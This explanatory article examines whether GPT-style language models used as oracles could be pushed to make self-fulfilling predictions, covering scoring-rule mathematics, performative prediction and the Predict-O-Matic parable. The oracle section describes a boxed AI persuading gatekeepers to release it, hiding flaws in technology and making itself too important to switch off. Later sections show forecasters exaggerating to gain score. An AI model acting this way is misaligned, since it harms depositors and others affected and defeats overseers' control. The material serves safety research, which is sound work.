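# Self-fulfilling predictions and GPT-style language models used as oracles

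## Text predictors, oracles and predictions that change their subject

A self-fulfilling prediction is one that becomes more likely to come true because somebody makes it or reads it. For example, a newspaper that forecasts a petrol shortage can cause one by sending enough drivers to the pumps. When the forecaster is human, this mostly makes it harder to tell who was right. It is more worrying when the forecaster is a machine trained to score well on accuracy, because it can raise its score both by describing the world better and by issuing forecasts that help bring about what they predict. The question is whether a GPT-style language model, which learns by predicting text and which people then consult for answers, would be under any pressure to make self-fulfilling predictions.

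### How a text predictor learns

A GPT-style predictor is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Its only output is a set of probabilities for the next token of a text, where a token is a word or a fragment of a word. Given "The capital of France is", it returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary, high for "Paris", low for "a" and close to zero for "giraffe". To generate text, a program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again, until it picks an end marker or the text reaches a length limit.

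*EMTeC* (2024), a study of how people's eyes move over machine-written text, gives a compact account of the training. The network receives a stretch of text from a large corpus and assigns probabilities to what follows. A formula then compares those probabilities with the word that really does follow and returns a penalty, the loss. The usual formula is cross-entropy, which for a single token comes to

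$$\text{loss} = -\ln p(\text{actual next token} \mid \text{text so far}).$$

If the network gave the actual token a probability of 50%, the loss is about 0.69. At 1% it is about 4.6, and at 100% it is zero.

Gradient descent lowers the loss. The training program uses calculus to find which direction of small change in each parameter would have reduced the loss on a stretch of text. It adjusts all the parameters slightly in those directions, then repeats the process with another stretch. The network learns whatever helps it predict the next token, including grammar and facts about Paris, without anyone programming these in. The calculation treats that token as fixed, because the text was written before training and the network's predictions can't change it.

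### Machines that only answer

An oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. Nick Bostrom first suggested the name, according to LessWrong's wiki entry *Oracle AI*. In *Thinking inside the box*, the standard early treatment, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) judged that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous.

A shorter companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, gives reasons on both sides. An oracle has no manipulators or factory, which rules out many ways of escaping confinement. A safe oracle is also easier to define. Libertarians, communists and religious groups would each want different values in an AI that acts on its own, but they could all agree on an oracle that stays in its box and answers accurately. The paper puts the difference at many orders of magnitude, based roughly on the length of the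 description each design needs, but advises against taking this measure too literally.

An oracle is dangerous because it talks to people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety writer, once played a boxed AI in text conversations with five volunteers, each of whom stood to win $10 by refusing to let him out. He persuaded three of them to release him. Five games with such small stakes are weak evidence, but they are some evidence that a gatekeeper's resolve won't reliably keep an AI contained, and a superhuman system would presumably argue better than Yudkowsky. An oracle could also hand over useful technology with a hidden flaw, or make itself so important to the economy that nobody dares switch it off. Restricting its output to "yes", "no" and "undetermined" would slow a persuasion campaign, but the oracle could still push people in some direction through the content of its answers.

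Most of these worries assume an oracle that wants something besides answering, usually its freedom. Self-fulfilling predictions raise a problem even without that assumption. An oracle that causes a market crash by predicting one still meets the specification that all the rival groups could accept, which is to stay in the box and answer accurately.

### Merton's bank

The sociologist Robert Merton named the phenomenon in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), which also gives its best-known example. In 1932, the Last National Bank is flourishing, with a large part of its resources in liquid form, when a false rumour spreads that it is insolvent. No bank can pay all its depositors at once, so when enough of them believe the rumour and withdraw their money, the bank becomes insolvent. Merton contrasts this with astronomy, where predictions of the return of Halley's comet don't affect its orbit.

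Merton defined the self-fulfilling prophecy as a false account of a situation which leads people to behave in ways that make the account true. He also saw that the error is hard to correct, because the prophet "will cite the actual course of events as proof" of having been right all along. In a footnote he described the opposite, the "suicidal prophecy", which changes behaviour so that it fails to come true.

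Requiring the prediction to start out false is a problem when there is no fact yet for it to contradict. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, replaces this requirement with a counterfactual test, which asks whether the outcome would have been different if the belief had been different. The bank run passes this test because the bank would have stayed in business if the depositors had believed it was sound. Instead, one depositor believes the bank is insolvent and withdraws, a second sees the withdrawal, comes to believe the same and withdraws too, and each withdrawal makes the next more likely until the bank fails.

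Biggs adds the condition that at least some of the people involved mistake the causal order and think their belief merely reflected the facts. This condition suits sociology, but it is better dropped for oracles, because an oracle that perfectly understands its own influence is more troubling than one that doesn't. The looser definition in LessWrong's *Self Fulfilling/Refuting Prophecies* is enough here, since it requires only that making a prediction makes it more likely to come true.

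The difficulty of detecting self-fulfilling predictions does carry over from banks to language models. Some banks fail because they were already insolvent, and a forecast of such a failure looks just as accurate as one that caused the failure, so a forecaster's record of correct predictions can't distinguish the two. Economic historians try to do so by checking whether a bank's earlier finances or an outside shock would have predicted its collapse. They treat a self-fulfilling run as a plausible explanation for the failures that neither would have predicted.

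### When a public prediction can still come true

If announcing a forecast changes the outcome, it may seem that no announced forecast about people could ever be reliably right. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, showed that this does not follow, and Herbert Simon published a similar argument about election polls in the same year. The modern statement by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, begins from Grunberg and Modigliani's distinction between a private prediction, which has no effect on events, and a public one, which may. Write $\hat{y}$ for the public prediction and $R$ for the response function, the rule that gives the outcome once people have heard the prediction and reacted. The prediction comes true if

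$$\hat{y} = R(\hat{y}).$$

A number with this property is a fixed point: a prediction that is still accurate after people have learned of it and reacted.

Simon's argument that some prediction must match its outcome can be shown on a square, with the prediction running from 0 to 1 along the bottom and the outcome from 0 to 1 up the side. The response function is a curve from the left edge to the right edge. Prediction and outcome agree at every point on the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. If the curve has no breaks, it must touch this diagonal somewhere. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends the result to several quantities at once.

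This also covers forecasts that tend to defeat themselves. Suppose a forecast that a share $x$ of drivers will take the bridge puts some of them off, so that the share who take it is $0.9 - 0.8x$. A forecast of 90% would be wrong, because only 18% would then take the bridge, but a forecast of 50% would be correct. Decades later, Grunberg (1986) restated the general point in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, writing that in most cases of self-defeating public prediction, at least one correct prediction exists.

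An accurate prediction is not guaranteed to exist if the response to the published number jumps. Suppose the government insures all deposits whenever the published chance of a bank failure reaches 50%, which cuts the real chance to 5%, and otherwise does nothing, which leaves it at 60%. Every published number below 50% is then too low, and every number from 50% up is too high. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) found that even in well-behaved economies, once there is uncertainty, a statistically correct forecast may not exist unless it rests on a very narrow class of data.

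Finding the fixed point is a separate problem from proving that it exists. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) notes that Grunberg and Modigliani's 1954 work dealt with the existence of a correct prediction but not how to compute it. In practice, as Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, the forecaster has to know the whole response function, including how far people will believe the forecast, and may never learn it. This was close to a fatal objection in 1954, but it loses force as forecasters get better at modelling their readers.

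The theorem also does not determine how many fixed points there are. Bank runs tend to have more than one, because each depositor does what they expect the others to do.

### Accident, honesty and steering

In a version of Merton's bank example with invented numbers, a forecaster publishes the probability that the bank will fail this month. If the forecast is 20% or lower, depositors stay calm and the bank has a 10% chance of failing. Above 20%, each extra percentage point in the forecast raises the real chance by two points, up to a maximum of 98%. This response function has three fixed points, at 10%, 30% and 98%. A forecast can do damage here for three different reasons.

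A prediction can change its subject by accident. Suppose an analyst misreads a bank's accounts and publishes a 70% chance that it will fail. Depositors panic, the real chance rises to 98%, and the bank fails. The analyst looks shrewd, but the 70% figure was wrong both before and after the panic. Nobody chose it for its consequences, and the analyst may not even know that depositors read the bulletin. Merton's rumour is another example of an accidental effect.

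**An honest fixed point.** A more careful forecaster knows that people will react to her prediction and wants a number that will still be accurate once they do. She takes her first estimate, works out what the chance of failure would be if she published it, adopts that as her new estimate, and repeats until the number stops changing, which makes it a fixed point. Starting from 25%, she goes to 20% and then 10%, where she stays. Starting from 35%, she goes to 40%, 50%, 70% and finally 98%. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld et al., 2023) studies procedures of this type, in which the forecaster holds the outcome fixed while choosing the best prediction for it, then updates the outcome. It observes that the result is honest and that contingent facts, such as the starting point, determine which fixed point is reached, so the forecaster is not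 choosing it to serve a goal.

**Steering.** A third forecaster works out that both 10% and 98% would prove accurate, and compares how well each would score. Under the loss formula above, the average penalty is about 0.10 for the 98% forecast and about 0.33 for the 10% one, because a failure that is nearly certain is easier to predict than one that is merely unlikely. So he publishes 98%, whatever his first estimate was, because publishing it makes the bank nearly certain to fail and so improves his expected score.

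The honest forecaster who began at 35% publishes the same 98% as the one who steers, and the harm to depositors who lose their savings is the same. A counterfactual like Biggs's distinguishes the two forecasters. If the scoring changed so that a correct 10% earned more than a correct 98%, the steering forecaster would switch to 10%, while the honest one would still publish 98%. The difference matters for safety because the honest procedure reaches a bad fixed point only if it happens to start near one, whereas a steering forecaster searches for one, and a more capable steering forecaster will find more of them.

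A system might plan to steer outcomes, or it might do so only through habits that training strengthened because they happened to improve its score. A "steering incentive" is a pressure, from training or from the system's own aims, to choose predictions for their effect on the outcome being scored.

### From imaginary oracles to GPT-3

For years the oracles in this debate were hypothetical. They included the Predict-O-Matic, a prediction machine in a parable that LessWrong dates to October 2019, and the counterfactual oracle, a proposed design whose score counts only when nobody reads its answer. In 2020, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* described OpenAI's GPT-3, a next-token predictor with 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier non-sparse language model. People could give it a task by writing the task out, perhaps with a few examples, without further adjusting the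 parameters. The likeliest continuation of a question was often an answer, so people were questioning a pure predictor as if it were an oracle.

GPT-style language models were an imperfect fit for the idea of an oracle. If someone asks such a model whether the Last National Bank will fail, it predicts how a document containing that question would continue, which is not quite a forecast about the bank. The assistants in use in 2026 are even further from oracles. They are first trained to predict a large text corpus (pretraining). Their developers then reshape their answers in post-training, often by reinforcement learning, which strengthens outputs that earn a high reward.

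Whether any of these systems has a steering incentive depends heavily on where its scores come from. Offline training uses data fixed in advance, which the model's outputs cannot change. For example, if a model learns from an archive of old newspapers, its predictions about a bank cannot change what the newspapers reported.

In online training, a model is trained on outcomes that occur after its predictions, and possibly because of them. Suppose a model's forecasts of bank failures are published on Monday, and on Friday a program adjusts the model's parameters according to which banks failed. A forecast that starts a run on a bank can then improve the model's score by causing the failure it predicted.

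Myopia means optimizing only the score of the present prediction. A myopic forecaster would never accept a worse score today to make next month's banks easier to predict, but it might well start a bank run today if that improved today's score.

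## What an accuracy score rewards when the answer changes the outcome

Whether a forecaster can raise their score by starting a bank run depends on the formula used to score forecasts against outcomes. Since the 1950s, statisticians have designed such formulas, at first for weather forecasters, so that nobody could gain by misreporting their beliefs. That guarantee depends on the forecast not affecting the outcome, as is the case with weather.

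### Honesty when the forecast changes nothing

Suppose a forecaster announces a probability $p$ that a bank will fail this month. The logarithmic score pays her $\ln p$ if the bank fails and $\ln(1-p)$ if it survives. This is the cross-entropy loss from language-model training with the sign reversed, so higher is better and a perfect score is zero. If the true chance of failure is $q$, her average score is

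$$S(p,q) = q\ln p + (1-q)\ln(1-p).$$

Take a bank with a 70% chance of failing, which nothing she says will alter. The honest report of 70% earns −0.611 on average. Announcing 90% earns −0.765, because the three survivals in every ten now cost her dearly, and a noncommittal 50% earns −0.693. Honesty wins for every other $q$ as well. As $p$ rises, the average score changes at the rate

$$\frac{q}{p}-\frac{1-q}{1-p},$$

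which is positive while $p$ is below $q$ and negative once $p$ is above it, so the score peaks at $p=q$.

A scoring rule is proper if no report has a better expected score than the honest one, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. The Brier score is strictly proper. It penalizes a forecast by the squared difference between the announced probability of failure and the outcome (1 for failure, 0 for survival). In *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) credit Brier with first looking for a rule that a dishonest forecaster couldn't game, in 1950, and John McCarthy with first clearly stating the general property, in 1956.

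The guarantee relies on an assumption that McCarthy also stated, that neither the forecaster nor her client can influence the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) draws attention to this passage. Most later work makes the same assumption, and so did the calculation above, which held $q$ fixed while $p$ varied.

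### A bank whose depositors read the forecast

Now let the depositors react, so that the chance of failure becomes a function $f(p)$ of the announced probability, like the curve on Simon's square. Take

$$f(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p.$$

The bank has a 20% chance of failing if the forecaster announces 0% and an 80% chance if she announces 100%. Each percentage point added to the forecast raises the real chance by 0.6 points. A forecast $p$ is accurate only if $p = 0.2 + 0.6p$, which gives $p = 0.5$, so 50% is the only honest forecast. Its expected score is $\ln 0.5$, about −0.693.

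Suppose she announces 84% instead. The real chance of failure rises to $0.2 + 0.6 \times 0.84 = 0.704$, and her expected score is

$$0.704\ln 0.84 + 0.296\ln 0.16 \approx -0.665.$$

She has overstated the danger by nearly 14 points, she knows it, and she scores better than she would have by telling the truth. (The exact optimum is about 83.5%, with the same score to three decimals.)

Boeken and colleagues split the expected score into two penalties, entropy and divergence, which makes the improvement easier to understand. Entropy measures how uncertain the outcome remains even to someone who knows its true probability. Divergence measures how much the forecaster's expected score drops from reporting a different probability. The expected score is the negative of their sum.

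| Announced chance | Real chance after the announcement | Entropy | Divergence | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 29.6% | 0.607 | 0.058 | −0.665 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.693 | 0 | −0.693 |
| 70% | 62% | 0.664 | 0.015 | −0.679 |
| 84% | 70.4% | 0.607 | 0.058 | −0.665 |
| 96% | 77.6% | 0.532 | 0.221 | −0.753 |

When the forecaster can't change the outcome, the entropy is fixed and she can reduce only the divergence, which is zero if she is honest. Once depositors react to her forecast, she can also reduce the entropy by making the bank's fate more certain. Raising her forecast from 50% to 84% lowers the entropy by 0.086 and increases the divergence by 0.058. Above 84% the trade-off worsens because the logarithmic score's penalty for overconfidence grows more and more steeply, and at 96% her expected score is worse than it would be with an honest forecast.

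Announcing a 16% chance of failure earns the forecaster the same expected score as announcing 84%. The bank's chance of failing is then 29.6% instead of 70.4%, and the scores match because both chances are equally predictable. Depositors would care a great deal about the difference, but a forecaster who cares only about her score has no reason to prefer the announcement that leaves the bank likely to survive.

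The Brier score makes matters worse because its penalty for a confident mistake never exceeds 1, whereas the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit. For this bank, the best report under the Brier score is 100% or, equally, 0%. Either forecast would be wrong one time in five, for an average penalty of 0.20, while the honest 50% would receive a penalty of 0.25.

### How often honesty loses, and by how much

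Oesterheld, Treutlein, Cooper and Hudson prove in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that the problem extends beyond the bank example. For any strictly proper scoring rule and any forecast that is not a certainty, they construct a response function under which that forecast is the only fixed point but another report scores higher.

The construction starts with readers so gullible that the event's probability becomes whatever the forecaster announces, which makes every report honest. An honest forecaster's expected score, plotted against the probability, forms a bowl, so it can't be highest at a point strictly between 0% and 100%. If the chosen forecast lies in that range, some other report must therefore have a higher expected score. The construction then makes the readers slightly less gullible, so that the probability moves a little way from the announcement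 back towards the chosen forecast. Only the chosen forecast now comes true, but the expected scores have barely changed, so the other report still scores higher. The bank example above has this form, with the probability moving 40% of the way from the announcement back towards 50%.

They also show that this is the normal case. If a smooth response function is drawn at random from a broad family, the chance that the best-scoring report is a fixed point, other than one at the very edge of the range, is zero. For a yes-or-no question under the logarithmic score, the reason is visible in a single expression. Starting from a fixed point, a small increase in $p$ changes the expected score at the rate

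$$f'(p)\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p},$$

where $f'(p)$ is the slope of the response, the number of points that each extra point of forecast adds to the real chance. A tiny misreport costs almost nothing, because the score is flat around the honest answer, while a tiny push towards certainty pays at once.

The expression is zero only if readers have stopped reacting to small changes or if the fixed point is exactly 50%. Readers had stopped reacting in the earlier bank example, where the steering forecaster published an accurate 98%. The chance of failure had already reached its maximum, so a higher forecast would not have improved his score. The present bank has its fixed point at exactly 50%, but the honest forecast still isn't the best one, because forecasts on either side of 50% score better. If raising the forecast by one percentage point raised the real chance by half a point or less, 50% would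 score best.

As for the size of the error, write $G(p)$ for the expected score of an honest forecaster when the true chance is $p$. On a yes-or-no question, the best report, unless it is 0% or 100%, satisfies

$$p - f(p) = f'(p)\,\frac{G'(p)}{G''(p)}.$$

Here $G'$ measures how quickly honest scores improve as the event becomes more likely, and $G''$ measures how sharply the rule penalizes misreporting. For the logarithmic score, the ratio $G'/G''$ never exceeds about 0.224, so the error can't exceed about 22 percentage points times the slope. With a slope of 0.6, the limit is 13.4 points. The forecaster's optimal announcement is then 83.5% when the real chance is 70.1%, so her error is almost exactly at the limit. For the Brier score, the limit is 50 points times the slope.

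The forecaster's forecast is 13 points from the real chance but 33 points from the 50% she would have announced honestly. The second gap is larger because readers' reactions move the real chance toward her forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues show that there is no useful limit on this gap once a one-point change in the forecast moves the real chance by a point or more.

They also simulated questions with five possible outcomes, using the quadratic score (the Brier score in another form) and 948 randomly generated response functions. The best-scoring report missed the resulting probabilities by 0.10 on average, measured as the straight-line distance between the two lists of probabilities. Moving 7 percentage points from one outcome to another produces an error of that size. The simulation shows that sizeable errors don't require a contrived example, but it didn't measure a real audience, so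 we can't use it to estimate the errors of a newspaper's oracle.

An accuracy score can reward an inaccurate forecast even when the forecast has little influence on the outcome. In the simulations, the error correlated more strongly with how lopsided the honest forecast was (0.41) than with how strongly the outcome responded (0.31). For example, suppose each percentage point of forecast adds only a fifth of a point to the real chance, and the honest forecast is 87.5%. Reporting 100% then gets the best expected Brier score, even though it raises the real chance to only 90%.

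When several forecasts could come true, the score also ranks these fixed points, and one that lies between two others never ranks first. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper's AI that forecasts the chance of a bank run, with fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%, so 60% can't rank first. Honest reports of 10% and 90% earn the same logarithmic score, but the score ends up favouring the run because depositors in this example react more strongly near 90% than near 10%, which means exaggeration raises the score more there. According to the formula, the best report is about 97%, which makes the real chance of a run about 94%.

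One commenter on *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, the forum version of this work, suggested that a case with a single fixed point is probably safer. That seems right about the choice between outcomes, but the oracle could still announce an 84% chance that a bank will fail and so push the bank from even odds to probable failure.

### Exaggeration under audit

An obvious response is to audit the forecaster. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds an audit to the model, with an expected penalty that grows with the gap between the forecast and the event's original probability. Chan considers two ways a forecast might move that probability. With drift, the probability moves part of the way towards the forecast, as in the bank example. With reversion, a confident forecast pushes the probability back towards 50%, as when supporters of a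 candidate who looks certain to win stay home on election day.

In both models, no strictly proper scoring rule makes the original probability the best report unless that probability is 50%, however heavy the audit's penalty. Like the score itself, the audit barely penalizes a tiny misreport. Suppose an event starts with a 70% probability, which then moves a fifth of the way towards the forecast. Under the Brier score, the best report is about 77%. If the audit adds an average penalty equal to the squared gap between the report and 70%, the best report falls to 72.5%. A heavier penalty brings it closer to 70%, but no finite penalty brings it all the way there.

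Drift makes forecasts too extreme, so those above 50% are too high and those below 50% are too low. Reversion mostly makes forecasts too mild, because a milder forecast leaves the event more predictable.

Chan counts any departure from the original probability as manipulation, which is awkward in the election case. If a candidate starts with a 90% chance of winning, announcing 90% cuts it to about 64%, so the supposedly honest report is wrong as soon as people hear it. The forecast that would still be accurate after publication is about 78%. Chan acknowledges that what should count as manipulation needs more thought.

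Chan proposes paying the forecaster a flat fee, so that only the audit penalty depends on what she reports. A human might accept these terms, but Chan says it is unclear how anyone would impose the penalty on an algorithm. The auditor also needs some estimate of the true probability, and if that estimate is very good, there is little need for the forecaster.

### Repairing the score

Another remedy for yes-or-no questions, based on the error formula, is to choose a scoring rule that keeps $G'/G''$ small everywhere. If $G(p) = e^{Kp}$, the ratio is $1/K$ for every $p$. With $K = 60$, the forecaster in the bank example would announce 52.5%, and the real chance would be 51.5%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that exponential rules can make the error arbitrarily small if there is a known limit on how strongly readers react.

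The scoring rule achieves this accuracy only by making the stakes very uneven. With $K = 60$, a misreport of a given size lowers the expected score about 22,000 times as much when the true chance is two thirds as when it is one half. An AI trained on such a score might predict well near two thirds and badly near one half. No sensible employer would offer a human forecaster millions of dollars for accuracy at one probability and a few cents at another. Every rule that achieves comparable accuracy provably has this defect.

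An exponential rule also gives the forecaster a preference about what happens. She favours the highest available fixed point if $G$ rises with $p$, and the lowest if $G$ falls. The designer could make her favour the bank's survival, but only by knowing in advance which outcome is good.

For questions with three or more outcomes, no scoring rule can eliminate the error. With two outcomes, a forecaster can only misreport by moving a probability up or down, but with three it can also shift to a prediction that would earn the same score if it were true, and readers might react to that shift by making the outcome more certain. The error proven to be unavoidable is small, about 0.013 times the strength of the reaction when reactions are weak, and nobody has shown that the best available rule must perform badly. The theorem applies to next-token predictors because they spread their probabilities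 over thousands of tokens.

To remove the reward for certainty, Boeken and colleagues propose scoring the forecaster on divergence alone, leaving out entropy. Every fixed point then gets the same perfect score, so the forecaster gains nothing by exaggerating or by choosing one accurate forecast, such as 98%, over another, such as 10%. But the scorer needs at least two outcomes produced under the same forecast to estimate the divergence.

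Suppose ten similar banks each receive a 50% forecast and seven of them fail. The squared gap between 0.7 and 0.5 is 0.04. Boeken and colleagues' estimator subtracts 0.023 to allow for chance variation, which leaves an estimated divergence of 0.017. This estimate is right on average even with small samples, and it works well enough for groups of similar banks, but not for a single war or election. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) instead makes several predictors compete with each other.

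### Optimal predictions and stable ones

Machine-learning researchers ran into the same problem while studying models that change the data they later learn from. A lender's model, for instance, may rate an applicant as risky, which leads the lender to charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. In a 2020 paper also called *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt defined two standards for judging such a model. In the notation of the bank example, a performatively optimal report satisfies

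$$p_{\text{opt}} \in \arg\max_{p}\, S\big(p, f(p)\big),$$

and a performatively stable report satisfies

$$p_{\text{stable}} \in \arg\max_{p}\, S\big(p, f(p_{\text{stable}})\big).$$

The notation $\arg\max$ means the values of $p$ that give the highest score. We test for optimality by letting the outcome change with each report we try, and for stability by holding the outcome fixed at whatever the current report brought about and checking whether another report would have fitted it better. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* states that the optimality of a stable predictor "cannot be refuted on the basis of the data that it induces".

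For the bank, a report of 50% is stable. A report of 84% is close to optimal but not stable, because it produces a 70.4% chance of failure, and a report of 70.4% would have matched that chance better. Oesterheld and colleagues show that with a strictly proper score, a report is stable exactly when it is a fixed point.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the gap with coins whose bias depends partly on the prediction. Some lean towards heads and others equally far towards tails. Let $\mu$ be a coin's natural lean, measured from a 50% chance, and $\varepsilon$ the strength of the prediction's influence. Under squared error, the stable model predicts a lean of $\mu/(1-\varepsilon)$ and the optimal model predicts $\mu/(1-2\varepsilon)$, so they agree only when the influence is zero. If $\mu$ and $\varepsilon$ are both 0.2, the stable model gives a heads-leaning coin a 75% chance of heads, and it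 lands heads 75% of the time. The optimal model predicts 83% and the coin lands heads only 77% of the time, yet the average squared error drops from 0.188 to 0.183.

They also studied retraining, in which developers deploy a model, collect the outcomes, fit a new model to them and repeat. If people react mildly enough to the predictions and the loss function is smooth and strongly curved, this process settles on a stable model. It resembles the honest forecaster's repeated revisions, but uses real outcomes instead of her estimates. Under similar conditions, stable and optimal models are close together, so the distinction matters most where predictions strongly influence outcomes.

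The word "optimal" can mislead here. Perdomo and colleagues treat the performative optimum as a natural goal because a lender wants low losses. Someone who consults an oracle has more use for a stable prediction, which at least describes what will happen, even if it also does harm, as the accurate 98% forecast of a bank failure did.

### What the mathematics takes for granted

These results concern which reports would score best. Oesterheld and colleagues assume that the forecaster already chooses its reports to maximise expected score, that it has beliefs, which its reports can match or misrepresent, and that it knows $f$.

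A forecaster who is wrong about $f$ can lose far more than she hoped to gain. Suppose she announces 84% to exploit the depositors' reaction, but nobody reads the bulletin and the chance of failure stays at 50%. Her expected score falls by 0.31, to −1.00, in an attempt to gain 0.03. If she only suspects that nobody is reading, she has to average over the possibilities, which weakens the response she can count on. A one-in-five chance of having no readers lowers the slope from 0.6 to 0.48, and 50% becomes the best report again. The exaggeration disappears completely here only because the fixed point is 50%; with a different fixed point, it would just shrink.

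The assumption that the system maximises its expected score is harder to assess, because none of these theorems describes how a system would come to do so. Developers can't give a neural network that aim directly; they can only train it. The scoring rule alone doesn't determine whether training, on live outcomes or on a fixed text corpus, produces a network that searches for the best-scoring report.

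## The Predict-O-Matic parable and the dispute over self-knowledge

Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, wrote *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* in October 2019. The parable is about how hard it is to tell whether training has produced an honest forecaster, one that steers events to match its predictions, or something that fits neither description. The machine in the story learns to predict by a process like gradient descent. An intern, an engineer, a mathematician and an economist give conflicting explanations of how it works.

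### Four accounts of one machine

The intern argues that several different answers to the same question could each come true if announced, so the machine must choose among them somehow. For the bank with fixed points at 10%, 30% and 98%, any of the three numbers would be accurate if published. Accuracy alone therefore can't determine which one the machine publishes, and the choice determines what happens to the depositors.

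The engineer doubts that the machine could take its own influence into account in this way. Predict-O-Matic stores probabilities of events, and its answer to a question isn't separate from the observation it expects. If it calculated the probability of an observation given its own prediction of that observation, it would be computing the "probability of an event given that event", which is always one. By that calculation, every prediction comes true, even one that people would defeat by reacting to it. The engineer also offers a wilder theory that minimizing error in one direction means maximizing it in another. Demski later called this a speculative conjecture that the engineer uses to impress the boss.

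The mathematician contrasts reinforcement learning, which favours a high score however the learner achieved it, with Predict-O-Matic, which only adjusts its outputs to be more like what happened in the past. For the bank whose chance of failure is 20% plus 0.6 times the forecast, a reinforcement learner that tried both 50% and 84% would come to favour 84%, which scores better. With the mathematician's learner, only about 70% of such banks would fail after an 84% forecast, so it would lower its forecast to 70%. Then 62% would fail, and it would lower the forecast again, ending up near 50%, where the forecast matches the failure rate.

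The learner might also never settle on a prediction. If the government insures deposits whenever the published risk of bank failure is 50% or more, then 5% of banks fail after the learner publishes 60%. The learner then publishes 5%, which leaves deposits uninsured, and 60% of banks fail. It returns to publishing 60%, and the cycle repeats indefinitely.

The economist first compares the learning process to a decision market, in which people choose actions based on traders' forecasts, and later to a prediction market, in which traders profit by correcting the current price. The traders are rival strategies inside the machine, which gain influence when they improve on its current prediction. Suppose that prediction gives a bank a 2% chance of failing, and one strategy raises it to 90% just before the bank fails. Under the logarithmic score, the strategy gains $\ln(0.90/0.02)$, or about 3.8.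 If it had instead raised the prediction from 90% to 98%, it would have gained less than 0.1. A strategy that can cause events therefore gains most by causing events to which the rest of the machine assigned a low probability.

A lone forecaster scored on accuracy has the opposite incentive, since she gains by making the bank's fate more certain. Demski suggested that competition among strategies, repeated over many rounds, would push events towards being as unpredictable as possible. One commenter showed how a strategy could earn unlimited points under such a scheme. Suppose it earns credit whenever it changes $x$ to raise the score $1-2^{-xy}$, but loses nothing when it lowers the score by changing $y$. Starting from $x=10$ and $y=1$, it flips $y$ to −1, which drops the score from about 1 to −1,023. It earns about 1,024 points for moving $x$ to −10, then flips $y$ back to 1 and earns the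 same amount again by moving $x$ back to 10.

Demski doubted his own reasoning on this point. He noted that the machine can affect the world only through the predictions it publishes, so any prediction that disrupts events is itself scored. The market analogy works only if a strategy can disrupt events without being penalized for the prediction that disrupted them.

### What Demski was willing to defend

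In a commentary on the story, Demski wrote that he didn't confidently endorse any character's view of what would happen. He intended the ending partly to show that nobody had got it right. He chose fiction because characters can state their views without all the caveats. He wanted to understand such systems more than to prove them safe or dangerous.

Demski thought the intern's picture of a machine choosing among fixed points fits logical induction, a theoretical method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. Logical induction finds fixed points by exhaustive search, which takes a lot of computation, and a designer can then select the best one. But he agreed with the mathematician that most learning algorithms make no such choice, because nothing guarantees that they reach a fixed point.

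He also considered the mathematician's contrast with reinforcement learning critical. In his restatement, the learner is told what it should have output, and the update then moves it towards a version of itself that would have output that. He tentatively called this "imitative learning". GPT-style predictors are trained this way, since each actual next token shows the network what it should have predicted. The AI safety writer Wei Dai had drawn a similar line between supervised and reinforcement learning. In *Partial Agency*, Demski described the resulting asymmetry, in which a system optimizing for truth responds to a mismatch between its beliefs and reality by changing only its beliefs.

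On a fixed data set, a small enough step of gradient descent improves the predictor on average. This guarantee weakens when the data keep arriving and may change in character. Demski argued that each step then relies on the future resembling the past in some relevant way, which it may not do.

Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, objected that all the characters discuss what the machine would do after unlimited training and ignore inductive bias. Inductive bias is a learning method's tendency to prefer some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. Many networks could make the same predictions on everything seen so far. One of them might contain an inner optimizer, a learned component that searches for ways to reach some goal, and the learning method might favour that network. Demski agreed, but added that inductive bias is hard to define precisely in systems that don't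 follow the rules of probability exactly. Hubinger's objection limits what the mathematician can conclude, because knowing which way each update moves the outputs isn't enough to tell what sort of network produces them.

### A predictor with no special place for itself

Two days after the parable appeared, John Maxwell's *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* (2019) offered a reward to the first person who could clearly explain what might go wrong with a predictor that had no concept of itself. Maxwell called such a predictor a dualist, after Descartes, who held that the mind is separate from the physical world. A current machine-learning system trained on data about itself looks for patterns as it would in any other data. Its world model, the internal representation it uses to predict events, may include a machine called Predict-O-Matic whose forecasts tend to be right, but nothing in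 the world model marks that machine as the one making the current prediction. Maxwell thought that such a mark, which he called an "ego", would probably require special code.

He then asked what happens when a dualist's own forecast matters to the question. He imagined a predictor that models most of the world coarsely and models whatever seems important in detail. If it is asked about a bank whose depositors read Predict-O-Matic's bulletins, it models Predict-O-Matic's next bulletin in detail. To predict that bulletin exactly, it must simulate Predict-O-Matic, which is itself simulating Predict-O-Matic, and so on. A naive program would run forever, which is useless but not necessarily dangerous.

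A more practical program would stop the regress early and use a coarse description, such as "Predict-O-Matic has a history of making gloomy prophecies that come true". The machine might then issue another gloomy prophecy, but Maxwell argued that it wouldn't have selected the prophecy for being self-fulfilling.

Maxwell also disagreed with the engineer, arguing that a predictor can't condition on its own answer while still computing it, because that would take time travel. The answer isn't among its inputs, so the calculation in which everything comes true never starts. He compared the predictor with a prominent stock analyst who believes a company's shares will still be overvalued in a month. Before publishing, she realizes her column will make investors sell, so she looks for one that would still be true after investors had read it. This search for a fixed point is an extra step, and Maxwell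 saw no reason a predictor would take it by default.

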